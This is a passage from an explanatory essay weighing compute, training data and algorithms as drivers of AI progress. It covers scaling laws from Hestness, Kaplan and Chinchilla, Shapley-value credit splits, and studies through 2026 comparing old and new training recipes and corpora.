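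Compute rose along with the data in these experiments. Each network went through its images four times, so the run with 300 million images took 30 times as many training steps as the run with 10 million. Some of the group's other results help separate the effects of data and compute. Each training step in the table processes 32 images.

| Training images | Passes | Steps | Score for finding objects |
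|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | about 150 | 5 million | 34.5 |
| Part of JFT, 30 million | 4 | about 4 million | 31.9 |
| All of JFT, 300 million | 1.3 | 12 million | 35.0 |
| All of JFT, 300 million | 2.6 | 24 million | 36.1 |
| All of JFT, 300 million | 4 | 36 million | 36.8 |

At roughly equal compute, 1.2 million images with checked labels gave better results than 30 million with noisy ones, although the training settings also differed. Tripling the training steps on the full JFT collection added 1.8 points with no new images. More steps on ImageNet would probably have added little, because that network had already gone through its images about 150 times. The main benefit of the larger dataset was therefore that extra compute remained useful for longer. Sun and colleagues wanted to make ten passes through JFT, but four already took two months on 50 GPUs.

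### Learning curves in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran a much broader set of experiments at Baidu, using about 50 years of graphics-chip time. They cut datasets into pieces of increasing size, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the best model for each piece. In every field they tried, the error followed a power law:

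error = k × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, k depends on the task and the method, and b sets how steeply the error falls. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.

For language models, "error" means the loss. The loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word before seeing it, and researchers average this over a long text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 13.5 percent would have a loss of 2.

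| Task | b | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in images | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times as much |

The last figure is only an extrapolation. No model can predict text perfectly, so the curve must flatten at some point, possibly before the loss has halved. The power law also fails for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did no better than guessing. Halevy and colleagues had suggested a threshold of this kind, but ImageNet was already far above it.

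Better methods lowered k but left b almost unchanged, so a better algorithm can be compared with an increase in data. Replacing the standard training procedure with Adam reduced the loss of a model that predicts text letter by letter by about 5 percent at every dataset size. That model's curve is so flat, with b at 0.094, that getting the same reduction from data would take about 1.7 times as much text.

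The best model size grew with the dataset too. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. For predicting words, the best size grew roughly as the dataset size to the power of 0.69, so doubling the text required a model 1.6 times as large and, with the same number of passes, about 3.2 times as much compute. Hestness and colleagues reached the limits of their compute on the largest datasets in every field. Usually the chips ran out of memory, and the longest runs took six weeks.

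### Text from the web

Next-word prediction has the flattest curve in the table, but its training examples are also the easiest to collect, because any text will do. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of more than 11,000 books, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). For GPT-2, the company collected WebText, which *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) describes as roughly 8 million web pages found through links on Reddit. OpenAI kept only links with at least 3 "karma" points from readers, as a sign that someone had found the page interesting or useful. A later version, WebText2, added links from 2018 and contained about 23 billion tokens.

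C4, a cleaned selection from the Common Crawl archive, was much larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists DeepMind's copy at 361 million documents and 0.75 terabytes. That copy was one part of MassiveText, DeepMind's 10.5-terabyte collection of web pages, books, news and code.

For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the company kept pages resembling text it already considered good and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, or 410 billion tokens. Adding WebText2, two collections of books and English Wikipedia brought the total to 499 billion. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but ended before using half of the Common Crawl text.

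### Sutton's case for compute

While these collections were growing, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computers they have now, which makes building in what people know about the task the obvious way to improve a program. In slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and a general method that can use it performs better. Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, list chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

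The ImageNet contest fits this argument well, since networks that learned their own features beat formulas that people had designed. Deep Blue fits less well, because its builders won only after putting more chess knowledge on the chip. But Sutton contrasts compute with built-in human knowledge, which leaves the role of data open. A program that searches through chess moves can use more compute without any examples, while a program that learns to recognise speech needs recordings. Someone could accept Sutton's whole essay and still hold that, for programs that learn from examples, breakthroughs were not possible until the datasets existed.

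Sutton's explanation has the advantage of accounting for the timing of many advances at once, because falling computing prices reach every field regardless of what people in that field do. Cheaper computing also makes it worthwhile to collect datasets that nobody could process before, so it may explain why some datasets appeared when they did.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

A year later, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss of language models depended on model size, text and compute. Nearly all their models were transformers, a network design from 2017 that relates each token to the others in the passage. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens of WebText2. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent when only model size was limited, and doubling the text cut it by about 6 percent when only text was limited.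 Doubling the compute, and dividing it optimally between a larger model and more text, cut the loss by about 3 percent. The shape of the network mattered far less, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

The most influential result was the recommended division of a compute budget C:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

A laboratory with 100 times as much compute should make its model about 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that big models "may be more important than big data."

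OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. Compute rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the loss kept falling along a power law. This is strong evidence that compute drove the progress, because the larger models did better without any additional text. Other companies then trained still larger models on about the same number of tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and used 270 billion tokens.

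Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their rule couldn't hold indefinitely. If text grows so much more slowly than compute, the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss achievable with that little text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that compute.

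### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion after training more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they fixed the compute at nine different levels and varied the size of the model at each level. Since C = 6ND, a smaller model could process more text for the same compute. The loss was high when the model was very small, fell as the size increased, and rose again when the model was so large that it saw too little text. The lowest points showed that size and text should grow at almost the same rate:

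N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51

A hundred times as much compute should therefore pay for a model about 10 times as large and about 10 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. The learning rate normally shrinks during a run so that the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI planned most runs for about 130 billion tokens and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. At that point the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues also used smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters,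 and Hoffmann and colleagues found that trends among small models don't continue exactly among large ones.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in 4.

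Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla is close to an ablation, though Chinchilla also used a better training procedure, and its larger amount of training text was more likely to include some test questions. The result fits poorly with the simple claim that compute drove the breakthroughs, and with the simple claim that datasets did. DeepMind got a much better model without a larger compute budget or a new dataset. Both models trained on MassiveText, which contained more than 2 trillion tokens, judging by the proportions in the paper, and Gopher had used only a fraction of it. DeepMind changed how it divided the compute between model size and training tokens, which is a kind of algorithmic progress.

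### Working out GPT-3's loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one equation to all their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because even a perfect model can't predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and A and α determine how large it is and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the extra loss from limited training text, and B and β play the same role there. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

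For a model with GPT-3's size and number of tokens, the equation gives

406.4 / (175 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 6,650 ≈ 0.06

410.7 / (300 billion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 1,635 ≈ 0.25

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

This prediction is for a model trained on DeepMind's text, since OpenAI's text and tokens were different. It suggests that by 2020 adding parameters could reduce the loss only slightly. Unlimited parameters would lower it by only 0.06, to 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's loss with 70 billion parameters.

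These constants were unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a DeepMind chart and refitted the equation to them. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions worse. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other experiments.

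The table applies both sets of constants. The fourth row splits GPT-3's compute between parameters and training tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total | Total, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
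| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| GPT-3's compute, divided differently | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited size, GPT-3's tokens | unlimited | 300 billion | unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 1.95 |

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the part of GPT-3's loss due to limited text falls from 0.25 to 0.13, so an enormous model trained on 300 billion tokens could do slightly better than Chinchilla. Even to match Chinchilla, though, it would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. With either set of constants, limited text added more to GPT-3's loss than limited size did.

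Still, data explains only part of Chinchilla's advantage over GPT-3. Although Chinchilla was a smaller model, it used almost twice as much compute because it processed 1.4 trillion tokens. Dividing GPT-3's compute better between model size and data would have produced about 60 percent of the improvement according to the published constants, and about half according to the newer ones. The rest required more compute. The better division would also have required about twice as much text as OpenAI had prepared, or repeating some of it, which the equation doesn't cover.

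The equation also adds the effects of size and text together, which may be too simple. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines that feature with exponents like DeepMind's. On one collection of training runs, its formula predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla equation's error. If size and text interact in this way, part of an improvement comes from both together, as it did with the inputs in the parish-register example.

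### Moving along the compute-optimal path

A laboratory that follows the 20-token rule has no separate decision to make about the amount of text. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D ≈ 1.8 × √C

Under this rule, every hundredfold increase in compute comes with a tenfold increase in tokens. If all laboratories followed it exactly, progress would correlate equally well with both quantities, and no statistical method could be used to determine which was responsible.

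This also explains how compute can predict performance so well without being the only cause. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using a formula whose only input was compute. OpenAI had fitted the formula to models trained by the same method with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such a formula can work if model size and the amount of training text grow regularly with compute, but it would fail for a company that kept buying chips after running out of useful text.

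Only training runs that leave the path, such as GPT-3's eight models and DeepMind's runs at fixed compute, can separate the effects of the inputs. Developers also leave it for practical reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. Many companies train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. The model mentioned earlier with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

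Even so, extra text can't make up for a model that is too small. With the published constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited text has a predicted loss of 2.04, still worse than GPT-3's 2.00. With the 2024 constants the gap is wider, with 2.17 for the smaller model and 2.01 for GPT-3. Extra parameters can't make up for a shortage of text either, since no model trained on 300 billion tokens could get below 1.94. Whether text or model size limits progress depends on where a laboratory starts. Going from GPT-3's smallest version to its largest with the same text reduces the predicted loss from 2.66 to 2.00, but even an infinitely large model would reduce it by only another 0.06.

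## 2022 to 2026: dividing the credit between compute, data and algorithms

A scaling law predicts how much one kind of model would gain from more parameters or more text. Researchers also changed the design of their networks, so a scaling law can't show how much of the improvement between two real systems, such as AlexNet and a network built ten years later, came from each input. From 2022, some researchers tried to divide the credit by fitting equations to the published results of many systems. Others retrained old and new designs and compared the results directly.

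### Averaging over every order

In the parish-register example, the new algorithm removed 10 errors per 100 words when the laboratory added it first, but taking it out of the finished program brought back 16. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, accounts for this difference by crediting each improvement with the average number of errors it removes when the improvements are added one at a time, in every possible order.

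Three improvements can be added in six orders, and the calculation requires the error rate for all eight combinations of old and new. The earlier table gives six of these rates. Suppose the laboratory runs the two missing tests and finds that the large computer alone cuts the errors from 60 to 35, and the 10,000 pages alone cut them to 55.

| Order of arrival | Removed by algorithm | Removed by computer | Removed by pages |
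|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, computer, pages | 10 | 32 | 9 |
| Algorithm, pages, computer | 10 | 31 | 10 |
| Computer, algorithm, pages | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| Computer, pages, algorithm | 16 | 25 | 10 |
| Pages, algorithm, computer | 15 | 31 | 5 |
| Pages, computer, algorithm | 16 | 30 | 5 |
| Average | 14 | 29 | 8 |

The averages add up to the full improvement of 51, so compute gets 57 percent of the credit, the algorithm 27 percent and data 16 percent.

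These shares depend on which two systems the laboratory compares. If the older program had also trained on 10,000 pages, errors would have fallen from 55 words in 100 to 9. The laboratory would credit 30.5 of those 46 points to the computer, 15.5 to the algorithm and none to the pages, because both programs trained on them. Yet without the extra pages, the finished program would misread 18 words in 100 instead of 9.

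### Ten years of results on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the Shapley value to more than a hundred image-recognition networks. Nobody had trained those networks in every combination of old and new, so Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to predict the missing results. It treats accuracy, the share of pictures that a network names correctly at its first guess, as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

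accuracy = σ(a) × σ(b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

a = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

b = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61 percent, close to the true figure of about 63. Ten times the compute raises the prediction to 66 percent, and ten times the images raises it to 62 percent. Four more years of progress, with AlexNet's compute and images, raises it to 71 percent.

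The equation uses the calendar year as a proxy for algorithms, so any gain over time that didn't come from more compute or more images counts as algorithmic progress, even if it came from cleaner labels.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
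| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, summarizes the results as roughly 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data. Data's share varies widely between steps. It is zero for the step from AlexNet to ResNet50, because both trained on the same number of images, but about a quarter for some later steps.

The study tested every network on ImageNet and started its comparison from AlexNet, which was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images. Its method can therefore give credit for images beyond that number, but not for the existence of the dataset. All of these percentages are consistent with the view that ImageNet made the 2012 breakthrough possible.

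Data's share is the least certain of the three. Without extra assumptions, Erdil and Besiroglu's fitting sometimes produced unrealistic values for the effect of more images, so they used a method that pulls estimates towards zero unless the results clearly support larger ones.

Direct experiments support a large role for algorithms. Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network with modern methods such as dropout and cut its error by more than half, without more data or compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 later networks and found that the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy, so the required compute had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate nine months, with a margin of error from 4 to 25 months. By their equation, the pace also depends on the target accuracy. The compute needed halves in about eight months for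 60 percent accuracy and in less than one month for 88 percent, because an old design might need an almost unlimited amount to reach 88 percent.

### What "algorithmic" covers in language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It started from the Chinchilla equation and let each parameter and token count for more in later years. For example, if better methods double the value of a token in three years, a model trained on 100 billion tokens at the end of that period does as well as one trained on 200 billion at the start. The paper compared the models by their loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of news text.

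The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to "compute scaling" and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. But compute is the product of model size and tokens (C = 6ND), so their figure for compute includes the effect of more text, as Epoch AI's summary makes clear. Their detailed results separate the two. This is how they divide the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012, an older design that reads words one after another, to GPT-3:

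| Source of improvement | Share |
|---|---|
| Larger model | 49% |
| More training text | 32% |
| Better use of each parameter | 2% |
| Better use of each token | 17% |

Almost all of the algorithmic share is in the last row. Models may have learned more from each token because of newer training methods, or the tokens may have come from better text. Ho and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish between these explanations. Data accounts for 49 percent of the improvement, the same as model size, if better text explains the whole row, and 32 percent if it explains none of it.

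### Millidge's case for data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters were wrong to label all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress", because much of it came from better data. Millidge compared Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2, which has nearly the same design but does far worse on tests. Millidge attributed the difference mainly to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages and would probably know more about old, obscure forum posts, which few tests cover.

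Spending also suggests that data mattered. According to Millidge, the training-data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. Few changes to model design or training over the same period seemed to have made as much difference as data.

Millidge based this opinion on experience in the field and gave no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was both larger and better than Llama 2's, and training on more text takes more compute, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Companies' high spending on data shows that they expect it to help, but they spend even more on chips. As a fairer test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same amount of compute.

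### Improvements that grow with compute

Three months later, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explained the 22,000-fold saving differently in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before the transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

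The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and one twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the compute budget, and extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget gives a factor of 352. Switching from OpenAI's rule for dividing compute to DeepMind's also saved more at larger budgets, reaching a factor of about 3.7 by 2023. All the other changes together saved a factor of 2.6.

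In total this explains a saving of about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and the transformer and the new division of compute supply 88 percent of the total:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.2 / 8.1 ≈ 0.88

If these estimates are right, much of the measured progress in algorithms depended on growth in compute. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and had only trained larger ones, their methods would still have seemed more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with an earlier transformer. The gain over the LSTM would have come from compute and the algorithm together, because much of the extra compute would have been wasted on an LSTM, and a transformer has only a modest advantage without it. Karpathy saw the same effect on a tiny scale when a miniature transformer did not perform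 well with only the compute of LeCun's 1989 network.

The evidence is narrow, however. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating the curves to budgets thousands of times larger. The group also tested only a few inventions. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply to this line of argument, lists many others that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Kimi have published, including a compressed form of the transformer's memory and a training procedure that avoids sudden failures. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold saving, but the saving may grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put it at 7-fold and 20-fold for large budgets.

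Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data in any of their experiments. Their total is lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they list better data selection among several possible reasons for the gap.

### Loss on a fixed text can hide gains from data

Millidge and Gundlach's group disagree less than they seem to, because Millidge had tests and practical tasks in mind, while Gundlach's group measured loss. If a company adds a million worked mathematics problems to its training text, its model will solve more problems. But it may be no better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article, in which case a study that measures only loss on Wikipedia would find no progress.

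In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks better data has almost certainly improved benchmark scores and useful applications, but probably not loss. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Ho's group acknowledged that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune a model to perform. The 22,000-fold figure may therefore include some gains from better text but miss many others.

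Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He checked whether this was plausible using nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. The data factor reflects the change from WebText, which GPT-2 was trained on, to the carefully selected educational pages used for nanochat. But Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so the calculation shows only that his account is possible.

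Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, revised his view in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. His best guess was that better methods and data together cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, though he thought anything from twofold to fiftyfold was plausible. At tenfold a year, the compute needed would have fallen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. That is hard to explain by model design alone, because the two models are fairly similar. Ho concluded that better data and improvements whose benefits grow with compute were both important.

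Ho found the argument for data strongest where one model learns from text written by another, which researchers call distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the teacher. But Ho noted that some studies had tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so he wasn't sure the numbers supported the argument. He also warned that his 2024 estimate might be far too high, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given time.

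### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment close to the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training corpus and one public language model recipe, which covered the model's design and training settings such as the learning rate. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo-2. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The last was UltraFineWeb, which was selected from much larger collections of web pages by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

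Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus with 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. To see how scores rose with compute, they also trained models with five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least three times each. They varied the number of parameters at every budget to find the best way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. All models split text into tokens in the same way and read passages of the same length.

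Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss, because some corpora are easier to predict than others. They converted differences in score into compute multipliers. With the 2025 corpus, the 2019 recipe needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score it reached with 10¹⁹ FLOP on the 2019 corpus, which gives a multiplier of 12.0. Keeping the 2019 corpus and changing to the 2025 recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7. The multiplier from better data was therefore more than three times as large as the one from better recipes.

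The two multipliers don't fit easily with another of their results. If the savings were independent, changing both the recipe and the corpus should save a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han measured a joint saving of 1.57-fold a year, and over six years that is only

1.57⁶ ≈ 15

Even the top of their margin of error, 1.65 a year, gives about 20. They call the gains mostly independent because adding separate effects for the recipe and the corpus explains 88 percent of the variation in scores among the 49 combinations. But test scores and compute savings can behave differently. A model with both improvements reaches the old score at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the newer recipe may help less at such a small budget. Some of the gap may also be noise.

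With a joint saving of 15, the credit each change gets depends heavily on which is counted first. If the new corpus comes first, it saves a factor of 12 and the new recipe adds only 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it saves 3.7 and the corpus adds about 4. The Shapley value averages the logarithms over the two orders, which gives data a factor of about 7 and recipes a factor of about 2.1. Data still accounts for 72 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, but its lead is less secure than the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 suggest.

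### Would the result hold for larger models?

Patel and Han say that their experiment was very small and that several features may have made data look more important. The benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English, which suits models trained on carefully selected English web pages. Models trained on The Pile, which includes patents, computer code and medical papers, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, though they might well do better on questions about law or programming. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate but few of the other settings, so some recipes may have performed below their best.

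A new training recipe may also be valuable mainly because it makes large runs possible. Training on thousands of chips can become unstable or run out of memory, and many inventions of the period prevent this without reducing the number of operations. They do little for a small model that would have trained successfully anyway.

Filtering may matter less as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this on pictures with captions, ranked by how well each caption matched its picture. At the smallest compute budget, keeping only the best 10 to 20 percent of the pairs gave the best model, and keeping 40 percent gave the worst. With 20 times as much compute, the order reversed. A strict filter leaves few examples, and a long training run has to repeat them so often that they lose their value. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough compute and a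 limited supply of text, language models did best with no filter at all.

Filtering data can still help at compute budgets far above Patel and Han's. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP that claims a tenfold compute saving for its own filtered corpus, DCLM, although most older web corpora in that study were within a factor of three of one another. The multiplier of 12 is therefore plausible for models well above 10¹⁹ FLOP, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for the largest models.

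The experiment also left out important kinds of data. Most of the corpora were selections from Common Crawl. Patel and Han didn't test text written by models or paid experts, and they didn't test reinforcement learning, to which they attribute many of the gains of the previous two years.

### Twelvefold beside the growth of compute

A compute multiplier lets us compare better data with the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over six years, the period that Patel and Han studied, that compounds to a factor of 5⁶, or about 15,600. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 4.2-fold a year gives about 5,500. The pace seems similar when comparing individual models. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier.

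| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better model recipes, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Better corpora, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 12 | 3.6 |
| Compute of the largest runs, at 4.2-fold a year | 5,500 | 12.4 |
| Compute of the largest runs, at 5-fold a year | 15,600 | 13.9 |

Measured in doublings, the growth in compute was between three and four times the compute savings from better corpora. Patel and Han's result ranks data above model design but doesn't rank it above compute. The table suggests that for the largest models, compute contributed considerably more than the quality of web text.

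The table counts only the quality of data, not the quantity, and in that respect it understates data's importance. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best-sized model for 10¹⁹ FLOP would train on about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. For a run as large as Grok 4's, the same rule gives about 40 trillion tokens. A developer who had only OpenWebText would have had to repeat it about 4,500 times, and most of that compute would have been wasted. The growth in compute was useful only because much larger corpora were available, so compute and text share the credit for part of the 12 to 14 doublings.

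### Why laggards catch up

Patel had made a separate argument for data in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel thought the gap was small because a competitor can send a leading model millions of questions and train on its answers. The leader's training settings and small design improvements are much harder to obtain, so Patel reasoned that laggards would take longer to catch up if these were driving progress.

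Algorithms can also spread quickly. DeepSeek and Kimi's developers published detailed descriptions of their methods, which any laboratory can use without querying a model. Ho's review offers a more general explanation of short delays. If better methods and data cut the necessary compute several-fold every year, a follower can soon match last year's leader with much less compute, whether the methods or the data are responsible. Ho also notes that copying outputs doesn't fully explain how Chinese models keep up with American ones.

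The copied answers also depend on the leader's compute, since the leader had to train a large model to produce them. A follower who trains on them benefits from that compute at a fraction of the price. We would therefore expect followers to catch up quickly this way if data drove progress, but also if compute drove it and the results were easy to copy.

The delay also varies between skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. If copied answers explain the short delays, followers should fall further behind wherever leading companies restrict access to their models, even when the methods are public. Comparing delays with and without such restrictions would provide better evidence than the average delay.

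## 2022 to 2026: human feedback, training environments and the supply of text

Since 2022, developers have trained language models not just on web text but also on people's judgments of the models' answers and on automatic checks of whether those answers are right. In a 2025 essay for Freethink, Jack Morris counts the judgments and the checks among the four new sources of data behind today's chatbots.

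| Breakthrough | Examples | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, 2012 | AlexNet | Labelled images from ImageNet |
| Transformers, 2017 | BERT, GPT | Web text |
| Training on human preferences, 2022 | InstructGPT | People's judgments of what good text is |
| Reasoning, 2024 | OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 | "Verifiers" such as calculators and compilers |

Wissner-Gross's 2016 list for Edge compared the ages of algorithms and datasets, whereas Morris asks what each breakthrough let a model learn from. Morris says each breakthrough was the first to use its data source at scale. That isn't true of web text, which Google was already using at scale in 2007, though it had no practical way to apply much computation to each word.

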